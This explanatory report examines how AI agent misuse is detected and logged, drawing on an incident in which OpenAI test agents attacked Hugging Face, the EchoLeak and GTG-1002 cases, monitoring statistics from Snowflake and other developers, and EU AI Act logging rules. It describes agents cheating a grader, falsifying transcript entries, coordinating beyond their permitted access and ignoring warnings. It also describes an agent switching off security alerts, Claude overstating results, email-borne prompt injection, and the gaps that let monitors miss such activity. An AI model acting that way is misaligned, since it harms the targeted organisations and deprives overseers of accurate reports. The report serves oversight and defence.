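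OpenAI had these records during the training, but for several weeks it did not understand what they showed, largely because nobody was looking for this behaviour in them. Its monitoring of written reasoning had concentrated on the company's internal programming agents, so it had paid less attention to research runs such as these.

OpenAI also found that most of the tasks discussed on the message board were ones no model had ever solved. These 198 tasks made up 22% of ExploitGym's 898 tasks but 93% of those discussed there. Agents with more time to reason were also more likely to join the board. An agent that has spent a long time on a task it can't solve therefore deserves closer monitoring than one that is making progress.

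| | Hugging Face | METR and Redwood | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main records | About 17,600 recovered actions and its own system logs | About 1,300 transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files | Its own systems, the attack runs and millions of other runs |
| Agents' reasoning | None | Full text | Full text |
| Main readers | Staff and GLM-5.2 | Three investigators and GPT-5.6 Sol | Staff, models and outside advisers |
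| Main weakness | Incomplete logs and no view inside OpenAI | Little time, unreliable AI readers and a restricted scope | An interest in the outcome |

### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

The three accounts agree that the agents were trying to cheat on the test, but they differ on what the agents were looking for at Hugging Face. Hugging Face inferred that they were looking for the solutions, and OpenAI also describes the attack as an attempt to steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to find out how ExploitGym scored their work.

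The investigators' explanation relies on the agents' reasoning and messages. Many agents believed their task was impossible and had already worked out how to produce the answer the test expected. But they thought the scoring program would read their transcripts and reject an answer obtained in the wrong way. They hoped that records of other ExploitGym runs on Hugging Face would show them how to get past this check. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI hadn't set up such a check.

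Investigators couldn't easily tell from a log of commands whether the agents wanted the answers or information about the scoring, because in either case an agent would search for and download files about the test. The difference matters for preventing a repeat, because moving the solutions somewhere safer would help only if the agents wanted the answers.

The investigators' explanation is probably the better one, since they could compare the agents' private reasoning with what the agents told each other. That reasoning may still leave out real influences, and the AI readers selected many of the passages. The 700 agents may also not have shared a single motive.

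Public traces provide a partial check on all three accounts. SC Media's *Dead drops in public* describes 510 files that a threat-intelligence team retrieved from two public repositories the agents had used for storage. The files cover less than nine hours of a campaign that lasted about 108 hours. The last upload was at 01:38 UTC on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues separately found that many agents, including the most important coordinators, had stopped at about 01:30 that morning.

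The investigators suspect that some outside process ended those runs, but they don't know which. Because the runs had ended, the attack was already considerably weaker when Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. Neither company attributes the stop in its account to someone understanding an alert, so it isn't evidence that monitoring worked.

In Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, published in late September, eight researchers used only public information and reported many previously unknown behaviours, including that the agents had ignored a warning from Hugging Face. Relevant evidence remained to be found in public sources even after three investigations with privileged access.

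### Did false entries reach OpenAI's logs?

Some agents falsified entries in the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they evaluated. All the cases they found were small, obvious tests. The researchers looked for subtler or more extensive falsification and found none, but they can't rule it out, so 7% is best read as a minimum for this collection.

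OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. The investigators, however, found false entries in transcripts that OpenAI had given them. The two statements contradict each other only if they concern the same records.

The two statements may not conflict. OpenAI might keep one log inside the environment where the agent works and another outside it, and give only the outside log to graders and monitors. If the investigators' transcripts came from the inside log, they could contain false entries while the outside log stayed accurate. But if the graders and monitors read the same transcripts as the investigators, the two statements are hard to reconcile.

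The word "affected" is also ambiguous. The investigators found that an agent's preparations for falsifying an entry remained visible in its transcript, so OpenAI could mean that a monitor would still have seen what the agent was doing, even though one result was false. OpenAI's statement also covers only the attempts the company observed, and appears in a discussion of both training and testing.

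An investigator could settle the matter by comparing each of the 96 transcripts with the record that a grader or monitor received for the same run. Wijk and colleagues didn't see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their remit. Until someone makes the comparison, an auditor shouldn't treat OpenAI's statement as proof that the transcripts are accurate. A hash chain wouldn't show whether they are accurate, because it protects a record only after someone has written it.

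The two accounts do agree that the agents were trying to fool the automatic scoring program, and neither investigation found much sign that they wanted to deceive people. Agents often discussed the falsification openly in their reasoning, which is how investigators found so much of it. This is encouraging for monitors that read reasoning, but an agent may be less open if it expects its reasoning to be read.

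### Would OpenAI's production monitor have caught it?

OpenAI ran the test without many of the safeguards it uses for customers, because it wanted to measure what the models could do. It later tried one of these safeguards, auto-review, on recorded runs from the incident. Auto-review uses a second model to check certain tool calls before the agent can make them. OpenAI reports that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested. It also says that the monitor it now uses on models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

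OpenAI ran these tests retrospectively and has an interest in the result. It chose the runs and already knew what had happened in them. It describes the auto-review experiments as preliminary and doesn't report how many runs it tested. It also says that hindsight has improved its ability to find this kind of behaviour, so the current monitor may have succeeded partly because of what OpenAI learned from the incident.

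The rate of false alarms is missing. Agents in ExploitGym, tens of thousands of them, had instructions to attack software, so much of their permitted work would look dangerous. With that many runs, even a low rate could produce enough false alarms that responders would overlook the serious alerts or decide, as they did on 27 June, that such activity was normal for the test.

A warning one day ahead would also have helped only if someone had acted on it. The responders on 27 June had two weeks' warning and a fairly good idea of what was happening. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. This rule might not have changed the decision on 27 June, because the responders knew the alert was real but thought the run could continue. OpenAI's plan to define which behaviours require escalation, including unauthorised coordination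 between agents, addresses that mistake more directly.

### Four other cases

The Australian Medicare case involved a longer delay. An agent gained access to a Medicare portal on 18 June 2026, and the Australian government learned of it on 10 September, 84 days later. The dates don't show how much of the delay came from a failure to record or understand the event, and how much came from a failure to act once someone had noticed it. Either way, the government couldn't investigate or warn anyone in the meantime.

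In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute detected unsanctioned actions by agents in its own test runs. As in the planted-text experiments, the testers could choose what to record and knew which actions they had allowed. Their results are therefore little evidence of how soon an ordinary company would notice the same actions among its normal work.

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's emails and documents. The security company Aim discovered that an attacker could make Copilot leak information it had access to by sending an email with planted text, even if the recipient didn't click on anything. Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. The two companies made it public in June, after Microsoft had fixed it on its own servers. Microsoft said no customers had been affected.

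Researchers demonstrated the EchoLeak weakness, but there is no known case of its use for theft. They first found it by looking for such a flaw, not through an alert about a real leak. A victim would have had little reason to complain, since the attack didn't require the user to do anything unusual. Microsoft's assurance is only as reliable as its records of what Copilot read and sent, which outsiders can't check.

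In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected suspicious activity and concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using its programming agent, Claude Code, in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations. Anthropic calls the campaign GTG-1002. The attackers split the operation into smaller tasks that each looked legitimate, and presented the work as defensive security testing. They succeeded in a small number of cases.

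This campaign shows the problem with judging steps one at a time. Anthropic, as the provider, could see activity across the attackers' accounts, while each target could see only what reached its own network. Over the ten days after detection, Anthropic investigated the extent of the campaign, banned accounts as it identified them and notified affected organisations. It also found that Claude had sometimes exaggerated its results or claimed to have obtained credentials that didn't work, so an investigator who relied on Claude's reports would have overestimated the theft.

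### Signals and delays

The delays in the table are measured between different kinds of events, so they can't be ranked against each other. The Hugging Face intrusion has two rows because OpenAI and Hugging Face had different signals.

| Case | First known signal | Who held it | Delay | Question answered "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion, at OpenAI | Messages between agents and disallowed internet access, around 26 May 2026 | An OpenAI team | About 46 days to the intrusion and 55 to the link with Hugging Face | Acted on; also understood, since leaders missed the significance |
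| Hugging Face intrusion, at Hugging Face | A combination of security alerts | Hugging Face | About two days from the first break-in to shutting the agents out | Possibly acted on, since faster paging came afterwards |
| Australian Medicare portal | Unclear; the access was on 18 June 2026 | Unclear | 84 days from access to the government learning of it | Unclear; the dates fit a failure at any of the three |
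| UK AI Security Institute's runs | Unsanctioned actions in July 2026 | The institute | Unclear | None evident |
| EchoLeak | Researchers' report in January 2025 | Aim Security, then Microsoft | About five months from the report to publication | None shown, since there is no known theft |
| GTG-1002 | Suspicious activity in mid-September 2025 | Anthropic | About ten days to investigate the extent after detection | Understood, at first, because separate tasks looked legitimate |

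The table includes only cases in which somebody eventually found evidence of misuse, understood it and made it public, so it cannot show whether companies usually record misuse and fail only later. Suppose that of 100 cases of misuse, 50 left no useful record, 30 left a record that nobody understood, and 20 came to light. A study of those 20 would find a record in every one, even though half of the 100 cases left no useful record.

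The same selection favours conspicuous incidents. OpenAI's agents crashed a server, sent tens of thousands of messages and attacked a company, which then announced the intrusion. An agent that sent one spreadsheet to the wrong firm would produce none of these signs. The published cases also come largely from AI developers, a government testing body and security specialists, who have better records and more skilled staff than most organisations that use agents.

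The published evidence is also selective, because the organisation responsible often controls it. OpenAI decided which records the outside investigators could see, and only Microsoft could look for signs that someone had used EchoLeak. These cases are good evidence that a well-equipped company can leave a warning unused for weeks, but they can't show how often that happens or how often there is no warning at all.

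## What monitoring and record-keeping look like in practice

Routine monitoring also produces alerts about ordinary work, which the published incidents don't show. Snowflake, which sells cloud software for storing and analysing data, has published a count of such alerts from its internal agent sessions.

### 610 flagged sessions at Snowflake

Snowflake's detector assesses whole sessions. It turns each trace into an ordered sequence of objectives, decisions and actions, and splits long sessions into overlapping pieces. One stage picks out items that deserve a closer look, and a second stage assesses them. Each finding keeps the identifiers of the original events, so a reviewer can go back to the evidence. If a model returns an error or garbled output, the system records a failure so that an unchecked session doesn't look the same as a clean one.

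Reviewers examined 610 sessions that the detector had flagged. They confirmed 21 detections, listed 2 more as candidates and wanted more context for 26. The other 561 were authorised engineering or security work. Precision, the share of flagged sessions that involve misuse, was 21/610, or 3.4%. It would rise to 8% if all 28 unsettled sessions turned out to be misuse.

Most of the false alarms came from people doing their jobs, for example reviewing defences, checking permissions or troubleshooting. Snowflake found that neither the technique an agent used nor the model's confidence was a good substitute for context. Reviewers had to find out who had set the objective, whether the activity stayed within what that person was allowed to do, and whether it had any real effect.

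The confirmed cases included people directing an agent towards misuse and agents going beyond what they appeared to have been asked to do. Snowflake designed the detector mainly to catch security misuse by users, so the review is a poor guide to how often agents exceed their task.

The published counts can't show how much misuse the detector missed, because they cover only flagged sessions. The detector caught 21 cases, which would be 91% of the total if it missed two, but less than 10% if it missed 200. Snowflake also doesn't report how many sessions the detector read, so readers can't calculate the share of harmless sessions that it flagged.

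Snowflake warns that these figures don't represent accuracy in production. The detector is its own, it plans to build it into a product, and outsiders can't check its reviewers' decisions. Still, Snowflake reported 561 false alarms, which it probably would not have done if it only wanted to advertise.

Reading a random sample of unflagged sessions would give some idea of how much misuse the detector missed, but the sample would have to be large. If reviewers read 600 such sessions and found no misuse, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.5%. (With 95% confidence, the upper limit is roughly three divided by the sample size.) Among 100,000 unflagged sessions, there could be as many as about 500 missed cases.

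### Why most alerts are false when misuse is rare

Precision depends on how common misuse is as well as on the detector:

precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

Here r is recall, the share of misuse sessions that the detector flags; f is the share of harmless sessions that it flags; and p is the share of all sessions that involve misuse. The top of the fraction counts correct alerts, and the bottom counts all alerts.

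Suppose a company runs 1,000 agent sessions a day and one session in 10,000 involves misuse, which is one case every ten days on average. A detector that catches 90% of misuse (r) and wrongly flags 1% of other sessions (f) would probably catch that case, but it would also raise about 100 false alarms over the same ten days. Its precision, the share of alerts that are real misuse, would be about 0.9%.

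Better recall barely raises precision. A detector that caught every case but still flagged 1% of harmless sessions would have a precision of 1.0%. Reducing false alarms raises it much more, as the table shows for a recall of 90%.

| Share of sessions with misuse | Precision if 1% of harmless sessions are flagged | Precision if 0.1% are flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 48% | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.3% | 47% |
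| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 8.3% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.09% | 0.9% |

The formula treats each session as one decision, so if a monitor judges each tool call separately, f has to include false alarms from the whole session.

Snowflake's precision of 3.4% is higher than the 0.9% in the example, but its detector isn't necessarily better, because precision also depends on how common misuse is. Assuming 90% recall, a detector that flags 2.5% of harmless sessions would have a precision of about 3.4% if one session in 1,000 involved misuse. A detector that flags 0.25% of harmless sessions, and so raises a tenth as many false alarms, would have the same precision if misuse were ten times rarer.

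Snowflake also mentions 98.2% accuracy in connection with the fast models it plans to use, but when misuse is rare, a program that never raises an alert could be more accurate.

Companies therefore often add a second check. Suppose it dismisses 99% of the false alarms from the example and keeps 90% of the correct alerts. Over 100 days, about eight real cases and ten false alarms would remain, a precision of about 45%. The two checks together would catch 81% of the misuse, compared with 90% for the first alone. This calculation assumes that the second check is as accurate on the cases the first got wrong as it is on others. If both models misclassify the same kind of security review as an attack, the second will remove far fewer false alarms.

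### What developers report about their own agents

AI developers use thousands of agents in their own research and programming, and some developers check the agents' work with offline monitoring. A model reads the transcripts after the agents have acted, and people examine whatever it flags. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, by the research institute GovAI, looked at what companies had published about this monitoring. At the time, GovAI knew of only two that had published anything, Anthropic and OpenAI.

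Anthropic and OpenAI both test their monitors with synthetic attacks, invented transcripts containing the kind of harm they want to catch. Anthropic reports how often its monitor flags them. But GovAI points out that a later filter may discard a flagged transcript before any person sees it, and Anthropic hasn't reported how many pass that filter. OpenAI has reported that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged, but this is weak evidence that the monitor works well if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour.

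The chance that someone responds to a harmful run is a product of several probabilities:

P(response) = P(monitored) × P(flagged) × P(reaches a person) × P(person escalates it)

Each probability after the first is conditional on the steps before it, so multiplying them gives the overall chance of catching an attack. With 85% coverage and 90% at each later step, that chance is 62%. A company that published only the second figure would seem to catch 90% of attacks. GovAI recommends that companies report coverage, the probabilities for both later steps, and the delay between an attack and its detection.

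According to a commentary by rud.is (2026) on Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, roughly half of the text that agents processed went through a monitor that reads both prompts and outputs. A second stage removes false positives and passes about 50 runs a week to researchers for manual review. Specialists in earlier tests needed roughly half an hour to diagnose a trace, so at that rate the review would take about 25 hours a week. The figure of 50 doesn't show how many runs contained anything harmful, or how many harmful runs the second stage removed.

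Anthropic acknowledges that its monitoring doesn't cover all agent use, but it described the specific weaknesses only in an unpublished version of the report. rud.is considers this reasonable but still a gap in transparency. At the end of August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had extended offline monitoring to most other internal uses of agents based on its most advanced models, so the figure of one half is probably out of date.

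Another gap that Anthropic disclosed, in chats rather than agents, lasted for months. Software meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on conversations with the company's contractors from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A lack of alerts can mean that a filter found nothing wrong or that it wasn't running. To tell which, a company has to compare the number of conversations it handled with the number the filter scanned.

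OpenAI published a longer description of its system on 29 October 2026. The company says it now monitors all tool use by models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, all internal use of its coding agent Codex, and most work by models more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking. It also admits that its misbehaviour monitors were not running on the cybersecurity tests from which agents attacked Hugging Face.

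The system has up to four layers. Small classifiers first look for worrying patterns in the model's internal calculations, and they are set to flag too much rather than miss something. A second model then reads the agent's recent conversation, written reasoning and tool calls. If it finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reads the rest of the history and reconstructs what happened. For sensitive work, a last automated step compares the transcript with network logs and other records, as an investigator had to do in the invoice examples, before deciding whether to alert a person.

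OpenAI also sends the second layer a random 5% of the activity that the first layer clears. If the second layer found ten harmful runs in that sample, the first layer would have missed about 200 in total. Snowflake's review lacks this kind of check, although the check can reveal only what the second model can recognise. Internal Codex use and the main training runs go straight to the second layer, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*.

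For Codex and those training runs, the second layer checks an agent at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work. Checking at that second point makes sense because the summary may leave out the rule that an action broke. But a turn can contain hundreds of tool calls, so an agent may have sent an email long before the check. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

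In a real case in September, the monitors detected within 15 minutes that a model in training had reached the internet, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. That is much faster than the response to the 19 July alert, when five and a half hours passed before the first attempts to stop the agents. However, OpenAI chose to publish the September example, and one success doesn't show how long a typical review takes.

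### How far outsiders can check these reports

METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher to examine OpenAI's internal monitoring between 21 July and 11 August. They estimated that 75% to 94% of the traffic from internal agents using models at least as powerful as GPT-5.5 was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. These figures are an upper limit on how much was monitored, since a monitor may not have read all the eligible traffic. The estimate describes the system as of 21 July, before OpenAI completed the expansion it announced in October, so it doesn't contradict that announcement.

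OpenAI received a 61-page report from the evaluators, while the public got a broad summary. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI could remove sensitive information and that the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses the evaluators found in its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

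An earlier assessment, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, covered more companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared non-public information about how they used and monitored agents internally, and gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' full written reasoning. METR concluded that agents at these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments" (groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission), but could not have made them hard to shut down.

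Participants could not veto that report, but they could leave the exercise without anyone announcing it, and could have information about themselves removed or made anonymous. METR admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and that its need for good relations with the companies affected its judgement. The public version is therefore probably somewhat more favourable to the companies than the evidence METR saw.

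OpenAI also publishes individual cases. Its *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, from September 2026, came with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour over the previous six months. In a case that OpenAI later recalled in *How we measure alignment*, an agent turned off security alerts because it thought a user's request not to send Slack messages covered them too. Such reports help other companies recognise a problem, but they do not show how often it occurs, because OpenAI decides which cases to publish. OpenAI warns that monitors may miss misbehaviour and that findings from its researchers' work may not apply elsewhere. An accounts office, for example, would have good reason to be cautious about relying on those findings.

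### What customers can see

Most organisations buy their agents, so their records depend partly on what the product offers. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025: 12 chat applications, 5 agents that operate a web browser and 13 platforms for automating business tasks. Seven researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent from public documents, websites and demonstrations, and at least one other researcher checked every entry.

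Ten of the 30 agents provided detailed traces of their actions along with visible reasoning. Six showed summarised reasoning without detailed tool traces. For many of the business platforms, it was unclear from public information whether a customer could monitor individual runs. Twelve agents offered no monitoring of usage, or only a notice when the user reached a limit.

These counts cover only what developers document, and a product may have better logs than its public pages mention. The researchers didn't test the agents, and only four of the 30 developers gave substantive comments on their entries. An agent may also show a clerk each step on the screen without saving it, which leaves the security team nothing to search a month later. "Usage monitoring" may mean little more than counting requests, which wouldn't reveal that one of them leaked bank details.

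Someone outside the company often can't tell that an agent was at work. Only 7 of the 30 developers published stable identifying details and network addresses that let a website recognise their agent. Six agents presented themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser. If one of these agents placed a strange order on a supplier's website, the supplier would probably find what looked like a human visitor in its logs.

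Control over an agent's run is also divided between the platform and its customer. Businesses use platforms such as HubSpot Breeze to build their own agents. Staufer and colleagues explain that the platform can't foresee every use, while the customer can't inspect the underlying model. The platform and the customer each hold part of the record that an investigation would need.

The Index covers products, so it can't show what share of organisations keep usable logs. Staufer and colleagues cite a mid-2025 McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies, in which 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents. That question was about adoption, and a company can experiment with an agent for months without deciding who should read its traces.

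Security practitioners doubt that collecting logs is enough. Zack Korman, who runs the security firm Embroidery, argues in ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* that a dashboard and a system full of logs don't amount to visibility, since OpenAI had the logs and still didn't catch its agents. This is slightly unfair, because OpenAI's staff noticed some of the activity in June, though they let it continue. Paul Cragg of NormCyber advises companies to record every action in a store that the agent can't alter, and to compare those records with the agent's own account of its work. Both men work for security companies, but the experiments in which agents completed an attacker's task and left it out of their final answers support Cragg's advice.

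### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act explicitly requires log-keeping only for systems it classes as high-risk. Broadly, these are AI systems that serve as safety components of regulated products or that organisations use in listed areas such as recruitment, credit scoring, education, policing and critical infrastructure.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help to identify situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially. They must also support monitoring by the provider, which supplies the system, and by the deployer, which uses it. Article 19 requires the provider to keep these logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26 requires the deployer to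 keep logs for the same minimum period and to monitor the system in operation. The provider and the deployer each have to keep only the logs under their own control.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since July 2026, postponed them. They will now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed areas and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Most systems already on the market by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly.

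Many agents will fall outside the logging duties even after those dates, because whether a system counts as high-risk depends on its purpose. An agent that adds up supplier invoices or fixes ordinary software is probably not high-risk. A system in a listed area can also be exempt if it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human decision, unless it profiles people. The Act generally does not cover research and testing before a system goes into service, so even if the logging duties had been in force, they would probably not have applied to the best-documented agent incident of 2026, which occurred during OpenAI's cybersecurity tests.

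Under Article 25, a company can also become the provider of a high-risk system by changing an agent's purpose, for example by using a general-purpose agent to choose between job applicants. The company would then be responsible for the system's logging, even if another firm wrote the harness and a third runs the model.

### Technical standards

Technical standards could specify what a log should contain. ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for managing AI within an organisation, includes a control on event logs. The control calls for the organisation to decide when to record events, at least while the system is in use, but leaves most of the content to the organisation. ISO and IEC, the standards bodies behind it, have also been drafting ISO/IEC 24970, a standard specifically for logging by AI systems. The draft sets out common requirements and an information model for recording events.

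Agents can identify themselves to websites with a general internet standard, RFC 9421. It describes how a program can attach a digital signature to a web request, which the website can check against a published key. Of the 30 products in the Index, only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests this way. The signature lets a website confirm that a request came from ChatGPT Agent. It doesn't identify the person who assigned the task or the step that led to the request, so it wouldn't replace the delegation identifiers that Mishra and Sharad propose.

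### Would the required records be enough to reconstruct a run?

Suppose a company uses an agent in 2028 to screen job applications, a high-risk use. The agent reads 200 applications, passes those in foreign languages to a second agent, compacts its history and rejects 150 people. One application contains planted text instructing the agent to favour its author. To explain the result, an investigator would need the tool calls with their arguments, a record linking the two agents' work, the text that each agent read, and the history from before compaction.

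Article 12 doesn't list any of these. It sets minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as faces. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. For the recruitment agent, the Act requires a level of traceability appropriate to the system's purpose.

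On a broad reading of Article 12, a log that can't show how the planted text affected the rejections arguably fails the article's purpose, because it would do little to identify a risk. But the wording also gives a provider some room to argue that a list of applicants, scores and times is appropriate for a screening tool. The broad reading fits the stated purposes better. Still, until regulators or an agreed standard settle the point, a company can't assume that a product with compliant logs will let it follow a run from beginning to end.

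The limit to logs "under their control" creates another gap. The second agent may run at a different company, and the model's provider may hold the only readable copy of the reasoning. The deployer could keep every log it has and still lack a record of the step that mattered, which it would have to obtain through its contracts.

Six months is long enough to cover a delay like the 84 days in the Medicare case. It may be too short for an agent with long-term memory, which can act on an instruction it saved a year earlier. Keeping full text for longer also increases the privacy risks of logging, and data protection law may require the company to delete some of it.

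The duty to monitor doesn't require anyone to read every trace, and the Act sets no minimum detection rate. The accounts office in the invoice run wouldn't have even these duties. Whether anyone could later explain the email sent to the bookkeeping firm would depend on the settings the office had chosen and which records its suppliers had agreed to keep.
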